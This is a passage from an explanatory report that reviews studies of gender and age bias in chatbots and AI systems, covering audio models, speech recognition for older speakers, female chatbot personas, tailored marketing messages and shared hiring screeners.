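A model may answer casually because the request was casual. To test this, Van Koevering and Field measured how well each request's score predicted the answer's score. The request's readability accounted for 25% of the variation in readability among job applications and 8% among emails. The researchers conclude that copying the request's style cannot explain the differences.

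That conclusion is too strong. Answers vary mostly for other reasons, such as their subject, and the gap between the two styles is small. Even a weak tendency to copy could produce it. A better test would include both the request's readability and its style in one statistical model, to see whether style still mattered.

A second check tested whether hedges and similar features had carried over from the requests into the answers and lowered their scores. Some did carry over. GPT-4's job applications averaged 1.06 hedges after a hedged request and 0.85 after a direct one. But this carryover explained only part of the difference in scores, and only on a few measures. The politeness result is better evidence that the models did more than copy these features.

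The rewriting may also have exaggerated the effect. People rated the realism of the hedged requests at 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the direct ones and 4.37 for genuine requests. The hedged email requests contained nine hedges on average, whereas only about 5% of full-sentence requests in WildChat contain any. Requests written by real women and men probably differ much less than the two test versions do.

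Some rewrites also changed the task slightly. One student asked for help writing to a professor about a grade, but the hedged version asked for guidance on how to write the email, which invites advice rather than a finished draft. In another example, the answer to a hedged request opened with a chatty offer to help. This opening makes the whole answer easier to read and less formal, but the user would delete it before sending the email.

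### Is plainer text worse?

Plainer text is often better at work. A colleague who needs the date of a meeting gains nothing from longer words. A difference of 0.3 school grades is also too small for most readers to notice. Formality matters more in a job application, where an employer may take it as a sign of competence.

Van Koevering and Field ran a small test of that impression. They asked GPT-4 to compare direct and hedged versions of its own job applications and resignation letters, 105 pairs in all, and say which author seemed more competent. It called 67 pairs a tie, chose the direct version in 25 and the hedged version in 11, and gave unusable answers for two. The results were similar when the question was which author seemed smarter, and closer to even for seniority and power. If GPT-4 had no preference, a split as uneven as 25 to 11 would occur about 3% of the time. That is weak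 evidence, because asking four questions raised the odds of getting such a split by chance, and no human judged the documents.

Even a small change in wording could matter if another model reads the document. Keita and colleagues found that male-associated wording raised models' salary estimates. If a woman's hedged request leads to a softer cover letter, a screening tool might rate her slightly lower, but no one has tested the two steps together.

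### What a voice adds

Many voice chatbots convert speech to text before passing it to a language model, so the model receives little information about how the speaker sounds. Newer audio models process the recording directly, so pitch and accent can influence the answer.

In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight audio models that were current in November 2025. They used 1,370 recordings in which women and men spoke the same words with similar accents. For each recording, the model had to choose the better description of the speaker from a pair of terms, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", or "logical" and "emotional".

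Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest bias. The odds that it chose the job with more women were 1.9 times as high for a woman's voice as for a man's. If it chose that job for 50% of the men, it would choose it for about 65% of the women. Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant bias.

The models that recognised a speaker's gender most accurately tended to be the most biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time, while Voxtral did little better than chance. A model that cannot tell women's voices from men's can hardly stereotype the speakers by gender. GPT-4o Audio always refused to name the speaker's gender, but its choices still leaned slightly towards the stereotypes.

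The researchers gave four models the same words as text, with a woman's or man's name in front, to test whether voice made the bias worse. The table shows the odds ratios for jobs, converted from the logarithms in the paper. A ratio of 1 means no bias.

| Model | Voice | Text with a name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.88 | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.45 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.37 | 1.06 |
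| GPT-4o Audio | 1.09 | 1.49 |

Voice increased the bias in three models and reduced it in GPT-4o Audio. OpenAI's safeguard against identifying speakers may explain the exception, but the study did not test that.

Pitch accounted for much of the effect. When the researchers electronically lowered the highest voices towards the pitch of the lowest, the models' choices of adjectives became about the same for both groups. A company that altered its customers' voices this way would need to check that the change did not cause new errors.

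These tests asked the models to describe a speaker, which few customers would do. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote profiles of two speakers, it used "collaborative" more for women and "authoritative" more for men. That difference could matter if an employer used an audio model to summarise interviews. The study does not show that a woman who phones about a refund gets a worse answer. It matched the speakers by age where possible and did not test for age bias.

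### Who would accept a chatbot that profiles voices?

Holtermann and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults, half of them aged 60 or over. Of all respondents, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them. The researchers then asked whether people would still use voice input if the chatbot inferred traits such as gender or age and adjusted its answers. Overall, 43.6% indicated they would avoid voice input in that case. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43% were definitely against using it, compared with 8% of daily users.

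Women were more reluctant than men, and younger people more than older people. The question did not specify whether the adjustments would help or harm the user, so the answers may reflect worries about privacy as much as discrimination. A company that relies on complaints from its most frequent users could miss the objections of people who avoid the chatbot.

### Does speech recognition work worse for older people?

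Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a guest says "Cancel my room for Friday the ninth" and the software writes "fifth" instead of "ninth", the word error rate is one in seven, or 14%. A missing "um" also counts as one error, but it wouldn't lead to the wrong night being cancelled.

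Earlier studies mostly found that speech recognition worked best for young and middle-aged adults, less well for older adults and worst for children, according to *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). Results for current systems are less consistent. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group (11.8%) with Whisper-medium, an OpenAI recogniser, but the lowest (2.8%) with Qwen3-1.7B.

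The recordings may distort such comparisons. Both results come from a collection called Fair-speech. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that speakers aged 31 to 45 in this collection had the highest error rate. The paper attributes this to poorly balanced groups, since there is no obvious reason for people of that age to be harder to understand. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), the youngest speakers generally had more errors, but the age ranges of the groups differed between cities.

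Speech recognisers' error rates also vary with the language and the type of speech. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Transcribe. Error rates were 0.2% to 2.9% for English speakers aged 50 and over, but the recognisers got 18.6% to 52.6% of characters wrong for older Chinese speakers. The gap may have several causes, because the Chinese recordings were conversations with very old people. Neither group was compared with matched younger speakers. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), three versions of Whisper had error rates of 8.6% to 10.1% on older people's spontaneous speech, partly because they left out hesitations.

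Health may matter more than age alone. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study of older people reading commands to a voice assistant. The error rate was 22% for those without cognitive impairment and 27% for those with mild impairment.

The evidence on company chatbots is thin. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of older Dutch people talking to a health chatbot. General speech recognisers did better than ones adapted to older Dutch speakers, although some recordings still produced many errors. None of these studies compared how often older and younger customers succeeded when making the same requests to a company's telephone chatbot.

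### How older people phrase requests

Older people may also word their requests in ways that chatbots handle badly. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 249 requests for a phone-operating AI agent from 28 Chinese adults aged 59 to 84. Most were under 20 characters. About 19% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it," and 13% referred to something on the screen without naming it. Agents did substantially worse on these requests than on standard test instructions.

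In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) collected 57 written questions about technology from 27 people aged 60 to 87. Half of the questions were at least 65 words long. The most common flaw was missing information, such as which device the person was using, but some questions included so much detail that the problem was hard to find.

Neither study collected requests from younger people. Zhan and colleagues compared the requests they collected with instructions that researchers had written for tests, and a 25-year-old might also say that the sound is too low. The studies show that chatbots need to handle vague and indirect requests, but not that older people make more of these requests or that a language model gives older people worse answers because of an older style of writing.

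### Removing the cue before the model answers

One possible remedy is to remove cues before they reach the model that answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, do this in three stages:

1. Software finds statements of identity, such as "I am a senior citizen", and a language model judges whether each one is needed to answer the question.
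2. A model removes the unnecessary statements and answers the rewritten question.
3. If the company wants a personal touch, a model adjusts the style for the user, and a further check confirms that the meaning is unchanged.

A question about a state pension should keep the user's age, while one about spreadsheet formulas should lose it.

The researchers tested the first two stages on Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. The users had 18 identities, including woman, man, teenager and senior citizen. To measure bias, they calculated how far the model's score for each identity was from the average, then took the mean of those distances. If a model got 80%, 81% and 82% of answers right for three identities, its bias would be (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67 percentage points.

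Across four sets of questions, the method reduced this bias by an average of 77%. Llama 3.3's bias on one set of factual questions fell from 0.89 to 0.15 points, and its accuracy was about the same as when users gave no identity. Many of the original gaps were small, although gpt-oss-20B had a bias of 4.5 points on another set. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity worked less reliably, and increased bias by 32% on a test of harmful requests.

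The first stage can make mistakes. In one case it removed "woman" from a question about what a woman's short hair means. The method also handles only identities that users state, and Zhang and colleagues leave writing style to future work.

A company could extend the idea by having a model rewrite every request in a standard style. Sharifi and colleagues tried something similar with 48 of the older people's questions. GPT-4o asked for missing details, took the answers from the original conversations and used them to write a clearer version of each question. Google searches then found a correct solution for 69% of the questions, up from 35%. Part of the gain probably came from the extra details, and the study did not compare chatbot answers to the original and rewritten questions.

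Rewriting also has drawbacks. Van Koevering and Field point out that users who do it themselves pay for the extra processing, and that a company that does it for them may override a style they chose. Rewriting can also change the request. People who checked 60 of GPT-4's rewrites in that study judged that this had happened in three.

### Why the cue is hard to remove inside a model

A vendor might prefer to make the model itself ignore the style of a request. Researchers can search the numbers a model uses to represent text for a direction that separates hedged requests from direct ones. Van Koevering and Field used these numbers in a small Llama 3.2 model to tell the two styles apart with 98.8% accuracy, and to identify the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7% accuracy. The results show that the model represents both cues, but not that it treats style as a proxy for gender, which they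 suggest models may do.

Finding the direction did not make it easy to remove. The researchers shifted the model's numbers along it while the model was writing:

new numbers = old numbers + strength × style direction

A moderate shift towards the hedged style produced uncertain, rambling text, and a stronger one made the model repeat "you" over and over. A moderate shift the other way produced text full of formatting errors rather than clear, direct writing, and a strong one produced repeated words.

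This probably happens because the style direction overlaps with others that the model needs for coherent writing. Suppose it has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a direction that helps the model build sentences. A shift of 30 units along the style direction is then also a shift of 9 units (30 × 0.3) along the sentence-building direction, which may be enough to spoil the grammar.

Van Koevering and Field would rather train models to write for the document's readers than to follow the tone of the request. GPT-4 already seemed to do this with politeness, so they think models could learn to do it with formality too.

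## How do chatbots present themselves to customers and address them?

Gender and age cues can also come from the company. The hotel chain might call its booking chatbot Sofia, give it a young woman's face, and have it write one loyalty offer for women and another for men. The company chooses the name and face, so it can change a stereotyped persona without changing the model. Stereotyped wording in the offers may come from the model itself, which generates most of the text.

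### How many company chatbots are female?

The usual figure for the share of chatbots that are female dates from a 2020 analysis of 1,375 chatbots, cited in *Are Female Chatbots More Empathic?* (Jung and Bozzon, 2023). About 77% were female, either by default or as the only option. The researchers behind the analysis used software to infer each chatbot's gender from its name, the face in its picture and the pronouns in its description. Female designs were especially common in customer service and sales.

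Many of those chatbots have probably disappeared. *Recovering customer satisfaction after a chatbot service failure* (Rese and Witthohn, 2025) cites research on 103 chatbots from the same online directory, 53 of which shut down between May 2019 and September 2020. The 77% is therefore a poor guide to the share in late 2026. Companies may also have copied ChatGPT, which has an abstract logo and no human name. Rese and Witthohn still rely on the 2020 analysis when they state that most customer service chatbots have female characteristics.

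### Why companies choose female personas

Companies mostly hope that a female persona will seem warm. Psychologists find that people judge others mainly on warmth, which includes friendliness and good intentions, and on competence. The common stereotype is that women are warmer and men more competent.

Rese and Witthohn tested whether this applies to chatbots. In early 2023 they showed 300 people in Germany, with an average age of about 30, a written chat about a new mobile phone contract. The chatbot was named Klara, Klaas or Klaro and had a female, male or neutral cartoon picture. It first offered the wrong contract in every version, then found the right one in half of them. Participants rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7.

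| Chatbot | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Klara (female) | 4.53 | 4.42 |
| Klaro (neutral) | 4.32 | 4.27 |
| Klaas (male) | 4.09 | 4.17 |

Only the difference in warmth between Klara and Klaas was statistically significant. The male persona did not seem more competent, even though the task was a technical purchase.

When the chatbot failed to find the right contract, participants rated Klaas 0.58 points less warm than Klara. When it succeeded, the gap was 0.28 points and no longer significant. Rese and Witthohn conclude that only the male chatbot loses warmth after a failure. The evidence for this is weak, because their direct test of whether failure affected the three personas differently was not significant (p = 0.29).

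Solving the customer's problem mattered far more than the persona. Average satisfaction was 5.22 when the chatbot found the right contract and 1.81 when it did not.

*Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence*, from Kiel, measures two parts of warmth, perceived sociability and perceived morality. In both of its studies, one of avatars and one of chatbots, female agents had more social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone real, partly because they seemed more sociable. Perceived morality did not explain the effect.

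A second reason for choosing a female persona is that customers may forgive it more easily. Rese and Witthohn did not test forgiveness themselves, but they cite a 2020 study that suggested this. *Untouchable them* reports a laboratory study and a field study with 826 participants in total. After a service failure, angry customers were more satisfied with female chatbots than with male ones, although the effect depended on whether the chatbot apologised or expressed appreciation.

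Other evidence suggests that a company can do without the female persona. In *Warm Her, competent Him* (Helme-Guizon, Broyer and colleagues, 2025), 474 people interacted with a chatbot presented as female or male. Its gender made no difference to how communal (caring and cooperative) or how agentic (capable and assertive) it seemed, but people placed more trust in chatbots that seemed more communal. A friendly manner may therefore earn the trust that companies seek by giving a chatbot a woman's name.

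Jung and Bozzon illustrate how much a chatbot's manner matters with Microsoft's Xiaoice and Tay, which could both pass as female. Xiaoice, which Microsoft presented as a sympathetic listener, gained millions of users. Tay, which described itself as having "zero chill", attracted trolls, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours.

### Do female personas invite worse treatment?

Critics object that a female service chatbot encourages people to think of women as assistants. Jung and Bozzon cite a UNESCO report that made this argument about voice assistants. When a user called Apple's Siri a slut, it used to answer, "I'd blush if I could." Apple later replaced the flirtatious replies, which were a demeaning portrayal of women whether or not they changed anyone's behaviour.

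Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, studied behaviour directly by having 402 participants play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do well if both cooperate, but a player who defects while the other cooperates does even better. Participants saw a label describing their partner as a human or an AI, and as female, male, non-binary or without a gender.

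Participants also predicted what their partner would do. A player who defects is exploiting the partner if they expected cooperation, but may simply distrust the partner if they expected defection. The table shows how often each combination of choice and prediction occurred, calculated from the published percentages for human and AI partners together.

| The player... | Partner labelled female | Partner labelled male |
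|---|---|---|
| cooperated and expected cooperation | 52.9% | 29.0% |
| cooperated but expected defection | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| defected but expected cooperation (exploitation) | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| defected and expected defection (distrust) | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Players cooperated more with partners labelled female, but they also exploited them almost twice as often. The reason seems to lie in what players expected. They expected cooperation from female-labelled partners in 73.0% of cases (52.9 + 20.1) and from male-labelled partners in 40.1% (29.0 + 11.1). The share of those cases in which they then defected was about the same:

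female label: 20.1 / 73.0 ≈ 28%

male label: 11.1 / 40.1 ≈ 28%

Players thus expected cooperation more often from female-labelled partners, but when they expected it, they were no more willing to take advantage of these partners than of others. If a company picks a female persona because it seems obliging, that impression may also create more chances for exploitation.

Exploitation accounted for a larger share of defections against partners labelled as AI (41.1%) than against those labelled as human (29.9%), and it was most common with AI partners labelled female. Men accounted for much of the difference between AI and human partners. They cooperated with 47.9% of human partners and 42.7% of AI partners, while women treated the two almost the same.

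The game differs from customer service, where a hotel guest, for example, has few ways to exploit a chatbot for gain, except perhaps by claiming a refund they aren't owed. The players also saw only a label and an icon, whereas a real chatbot's replies could strengthen or weaken the stereotype.

The larger worry is that people will treat women the way they have learned to treat chatbots. Bazazi and colleagues raise this possibility but measured only how players treated their partners in the game. According to LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, human-like features can encourage cooperation but may also reinforce existing gender biases, which creates a dilemma for designers. Jung and Bozzon call the harm to society hypothetical and its consequences "still not fully known".

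A company could help settle the question by randomly giving customers a female, male or abstract chatbot, transferring some of them to a human employee with a woman's name, and comparing how each group treats her. If customers who had just used the female chatbot were ruder or more demanding, that would be evidence of a carry-over. The studies of warmth and satisfaction cannot provide this evidence because they measure only what people think of the chatbot.

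### Neutral personas

Even if a company makes its chatbot gender-neutral to avoid bias, people may still assign it a gender. Rese and Witthohn chose a picture for the chatbot Klaro that 28 people in a preliminary test had rated 4.25 on a scale from 1 (male) to 7 (female), near the middle. In the main experiment, with the name attached, participants rated it 3.21, on the male side. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people typically perceived ChatGPT as male, unless the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support.

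A neutral persona does not seem to have major drawbacks. Klaro did not differ significantly from Klara in warmth or competence. Jung and Bozzon report that gender-ambiguous voices have scored poorly on likeability and trust, but they think text chatbots might avoid this because voices prompt social reactions more easily than text does. They also cite evidence that a less human-like design lowers the risk of bad reviews from angry customers.

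However, players in the cooperation game still exploited partners with neutral labels. Exploitation made up 44.8% of defections against partners labelled non-binary and 36.7% of those against partners without a gender. Overall, players treated these partners much like female ones. They treated partners labelled male differently because they expected them to defect. Removing a chatbot's female name may therefore avoid portraying women as servants without changing how customers behave.

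Jung and Bozzon suggest two other approaches. A company could give a male chatbot a warm manner, which would separate kindness from femininity, or keep a female chatbot but have it respond firmly to abuse. They offer both as ideas for research, so a company that adopts either should test it on its own customers.

### The persona's apparent age

A persona's gender and age can jointly affect how customers see it. Jung and Bozzon suggest that people would expect a chatbot presented as a grandmother to be warm but not very competent, and one presented as a teenage girl to be competent but less warm. If that is right, an older female persona might seem friendly when greeting a customer but untrustworthy when answering a technical question. Using only young personas would avoid that reaction but leave older women out of the company's public image.

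The customer's age may matter too. In Rese and Witthohn's experiment, older participants rated Klara as less warm than younger ones did. Few of the participants were old, so the result is weak evidence about pensioners. Still, a persona that appeals to customers in their twenties may not appeal to everyone.

### Writing for women, men and age groups

A company that knows a customer's gender or age can ask a model to tailor a message to that customer. *Who Gets Which Message?*, published in January 2026, examines how three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large) tailor messages in this way. The messages were about energy and climate, not products.

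In the main test, each model wrote 440 messages of about 50 words. Half were for women and half for men, divided equally among four age groups. The prompts also gave a US region, a theme such as the economy or patriotism, and a position for or against fossil fuels. Every combination appeared once, so the messages for women and men had the same mix of themes, regions and positions.

To compare how forceful the messages were, the study uses a Persuasion Bias Index made of three parts:

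agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) / (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)

certainty = (certain words − hedges) / (certain words + hedges)

commands = 0.1 × number of imperative verbs

index = agency + certainty + commands

High-agency verbs present someone as in control. Words that express certainty include "will" and "must", and hedges include "might" and "could". Suppose a message has three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, one "will", no hedges and two commands. Its agency is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, its certainty is 1 and its commands add 0.2, so the index is 1.7. Replacing "will" with "might" would lower the index to −0.3.

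The table gives the average index for each audience.

| Audience | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Men | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Ages 18–24 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Ages 25–44 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Ages 45–64 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ages 65 and over | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

All three models wrote more forcefully for men, although the difference was not significant for Mistral Large. The most consistent difference was in certainty, as every model hedged significantly more with women. However, all three models' messages for women contained slightly more commands, and this difference was significant for Mistral Large.

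Age had no consistent effect on the index. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were most forceful with people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral Large with those over 65. These scores do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that messages for younger people are more assertive.

Word choice followed age stereotypes more clearly. All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to any older group. GPT-4o's messages to people over 65 favoured words such as "safety", "warmth" and "grandchild", and used "innovation", "career" and "opportunity" relatively rarely. Some of this is reasonable, since fewer people over 65 are building a career, but many have no grandchildren and some would rather read about innovation.

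The index is a rough measure. It counts "can" as a hedge, so a message telling women "we can power our homes" scores as hesitant even though it is meant to sound confident. It counts "shall" as a sign of certainty even in the question "Shall we?", and the software seems to have tagged "trips" in "fishing trips" as a verb. Only 70 of Llama 3.3's 440 messages contained any of the verbs needed for an agency score, so the gender gap in its scores depends mainly on hedging.

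The abstract also states that adding themes and regions made the differences larger. A simpler test without them produced only 48 messages, too few for a reliable index, so none was calculated. It is therefore unknown whether the extra context made the models more forceful towards men. The study did not report separate results for older women and older men.

### From climate messages to marketing

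If models write about products the way they wrote about energy, a bank's chatbot might tell men that a savings account "will" help them and women that it "could". This is an inference, and it may not hold because product marketing has its own conventions. The study also did not measure how the messages affected readers.

It is unclear whether such a difference would disadvantage men or women. The more forceful message might persuade more men to open a good account, but if the benefit is uncertain, women receive the more honest advertisement because it says "could". The differences in subject matter are easier to criticise, because a woman who reads only about comfort and family may never learn that the account suits a business.

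A marketing team can check for gender and age bias with a paired audit, in which it asks the chatbot for the same offer for a woman and a man at several ages. The team compares the facts first, then the tone. Every version should mention the same price, main benefits and conditions. If only the men's version mentions a discount, women may pay more, which is a problem beyond stereotyping.

### When a chatbot replaces the telephone

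Older customers can lose service even if the chatbot answers everyone equally well. Suppose the hotel chain closes its telephone line, and 1,000 customers under 60 and 1,000 customers over 60 need to change a booking. Suppose also that 95% of the younger customers and 70% of the older ones try the chatbot. The table uses these invented figures to compare two situations.

| | Younger customers helped | Older customers helped |
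|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves 80% of requests from both groups | 760 | 560 |
| Chatbot solves 80% for younger users and 70% for older users | 760 | 490 |

In the first row, the chatbot succeeds equally often with both groups, but 200 fewer older customers get help. Closing the telephone line causes this gap, and making the model fairer would not remove it. In the second row, the gap grows to 270 because the chatbot works less well for the older people who use it.

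Chatbot use plausibly differs by age, since Rese and Witthohn cite surveys in which younger people were more willing than older people to use them. Customers with no alternative may still try a chatbot reluctantly. But a company that closes its telephone line because a chatbot trial with 30-year-olds went well risks serving its other customers poorly.

The 70 failed requests could still have causes other than a biased model. The text may be too small, the chat may close after two minutes without a reply, or the customer may need a code sent to a mobile phone she doesn't own. On a voice line, the software may get her words wrong. A better model would not fix these design faults. An example of model bias would be a shorter or vaguer answer given because the customer record shows a birth year of 1948.

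Two tests can help to separate these causes:

1. Run a paired audit of the customer's birth year. If the answers get worse for older customers, the model or its instructions are at fault.
2. Watch older and younger customers try to complete the same task. If older customers fail more often although the first test found no difference, the company should examine the screens, time limits, login and speech recognition.

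The second test should include people who rarely use chatbots. Records of completed chats leave out everyone who gave up before starting, so they can make the service look equally good for all ages.

Complaints are not a reliable substitute for testing. Rese and Witthohn cite research showing that most dissatisfied customers do not complain, and a customer who cannot get past the chatbot may have no easy way to complain. The company would learn more by following up with a sample of older customers who contacted it before the change but have not since.

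Letting customers reach a human employee addresses both poor design and bias. Rese and Witthohn cite a study in which customers reacted less emotionally to a chatbot's failure if they knew from the start that a human employee was available than if they learned it late. For the hotel chain, that would mean showing a telephone number on the first screen. Printing the number on bills and letters too would help the 300 older customers in the example who never try the chatbot.

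## When does a chatbot enlarge an inequality?

A biased chatbot may just repeat an existing inequality. The inequality can grow if many employers use the same model, if staff adopt its biases, if a small pay gap lasts for decades, or if the chatbot's output becomes training data for later models. Researchers have measured parts of each process, but seldom for gender or age.

### Many employers, one screener

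Suppose ten employers each have a one-half chance of rejecting an applicant, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten reject her is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. If all ten use one screener that gives them all the same answer, the chance is one half. The average number of rejections is five either way, but the shared screener concentrates rejections on the same people.

Now suppose a screener rejects 50% of younger applicants and 55% of older ones.

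| | Rejected by one employer | Rejected by all ten, independent decisions | Rejected by all ten, shared screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50% | 0.10% | 50% |
| Older | 55% | 0.25% | 55% |

Whether sharing the screener enlarges the inequality depends on the measure. The gap in total exclusion widens from less than 0.2 percentage points to 5 points, but the ratio of the older group's risk to the younger group's falls from about 2.6 to 1.1. The gap in points shows how many more older people are shut out.

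Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. Two firms that use the same algorithm can make worse choices overall than two firms that use less accurate but independent methods, because firms that share an algorithm underrate the same good candidates. Their result concerns the quality of hires, not differences between groups.

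Later theoretical work is less pessimistic. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a model in which sharing an algorithm can make applicants better off on average, and argues that outcomes can improve greatly if firms respond strategically to the algorithm's scores instead of just following them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm could average many separate assessments, which would cancel out some of their errors. However, averaging would not remove a bias common to all the assessments.

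### Shared rejections in real hiring

The best evidence from real applicants comes from pymetrics, a company that scores people on online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would have rejected only about 3% from all four (0.418^4). Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, also more than independent decisions would produce.

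The researchers then had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But in a simulation of more realistic job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Shared rejections in that experiment were about as common as expected by chance. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters deciding independently might agree on whom to reject.

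The pymetrics models were not chatbots, and the study reports group differences only by race. It shows that shared rejections occur in practice, but not that they widen gaps by gender or age.

### Do different language models reject the same people?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm uses the same model and gets the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. Somewhat more applicants were also left without interviews when firms used models from one company, or only the latest models, than when they chose models at random, but these differences were small compared with the effect of all firms using the same model.

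Bone and colleagues provide evidence on age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models chose that person in fewer than half of the trials. If each model had independently had a 50% chance of doing so, about 1.1% of applicants would have been excluded (11/1,024). The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

Most of the increase came from closer agreement about applicants' skills and background, which may be good for employers. But after post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of age, gender and race, exclusion rates rose from 2.9–8.3% to 12.2–21.7%. As in the invented example, the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew, from 5.4 to 9.5 points, while the ratio between them fell.

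These ten models came from ten developers, so employers cannot assume that buying from different vendors will give applicants independent chances. The study shows that post-training widened the age gap in exclusion. It does not show that the models produce a wider gap than people do, because it did not observe real employers or ask recruiters to judge the same applicants.

### People who follow the recommendation

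Many employers have a person check the software's decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. It then tests whether human review corrects a biased recommendation.

The researchers analysed the choices of 528 people from an online panel in the United States, not from recruitment departments. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants. Two white men and two men from one other racial group were similarly qualified, and the fifth applicant was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the recommendations and based the moderate levels of bias on tests of real language models. The table gives the estimated results for high-status jobs.

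| Recommendations favouring white applicants | Participants favouring white applicants |
|---|---|
| No recommendations shown | 49% |
| 0% | 9% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

Participants treated the groups about equally when working alone, but followed a moderately biased tool almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Their review reduced only the most extreme bias. The tool therefore created an inequality that was largely absent when people worked alone, and adding human review mostly left the tool's bias in place.

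Even participants who considered the recommendations poor could be swayed by them. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that recruiters' training include implicit association tests, which are timed sorting tasks meant to reveal unconscious associations. Taking one first seemed to make participants' choices about 13% less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

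All the applicants in that experiment were men, so applying the result to gender requires an inference. *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested gender directly, using a leadership job in electrical engineering. High AI scores raised participants' ratings of men more than their ratings of women. If that preliminary result holds, even a chatbot that scores women and men equally could widen a gap, because people give men more credit for high scores.

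People can also absorb a bias and apply it later. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 100 people which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Participants then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. White men's share of the choices then rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. Women's share, summed from the published figures, fell from 46.3% to 41.6%, while it rose slightly in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

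The effect resembles the one Guilbeault and colleagues found for image searches. A recruiter who sees a chatbot's stereotyped illustrations or sample profiles might later apply the stereotype to a decision made without the chatbot. Glickman and Sharot did not test this in hiring, and they do not know how long the effect lasts.

### A small pay gap over 30 years

The smallest gap in salary targets that Born and colleagues found in their test of four models was $1,594. Suppose a woman and a man follow the advice, get exactly what they ask for, stay in work for 30 years and receive 3% raises every year. The total difference in their pay is:

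1,594 × (1.03^30 − 1) / 0.03 ≈ 1,594 × 47.58 ≈ $75,800

The yearly difference grows from $1,594 to about $3,760. Without raises, the total would be $47,820. If prices also rose by 3% a year, the $75,800 would be worth the same $47,820 in first-year dollars.

The result depends most on the first two assumptions. If the employer settles halfway between its own offer and each request, the total falls to about $37,900. If the woman ignores the advice, or the employer pays a fixed rate, the chatbot may cause no gap. The calculation also leaves out tax, interest, pensions and career breaks.

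If a woman starts on 2% less than a man and both receive the same percentage raises, she still earns 2% less after 30 years. The gap widens only if something lowers her pay further relative to his. For example, if each new employer bases its offer on her current pay, and a chatbot lowers her target salary by another 1% at each of three job changes, the gap grows by about three percentage points. Advice to seek flexible hours instead of shares or client work could also widen it, if those choices lead to fewer promotions. Nobody has measured either effect in people who receive such advice.

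### When outputs become training data

Glickman and Sharot created a feedback loop in the laboratory. Fifty people looked at groups of faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. An image-recognition model trained on their answers labeled the groups "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then worked with the model, and their "sad" answers rose from 49.9% to 56.3% overall, reaching 61.4% in the last round.

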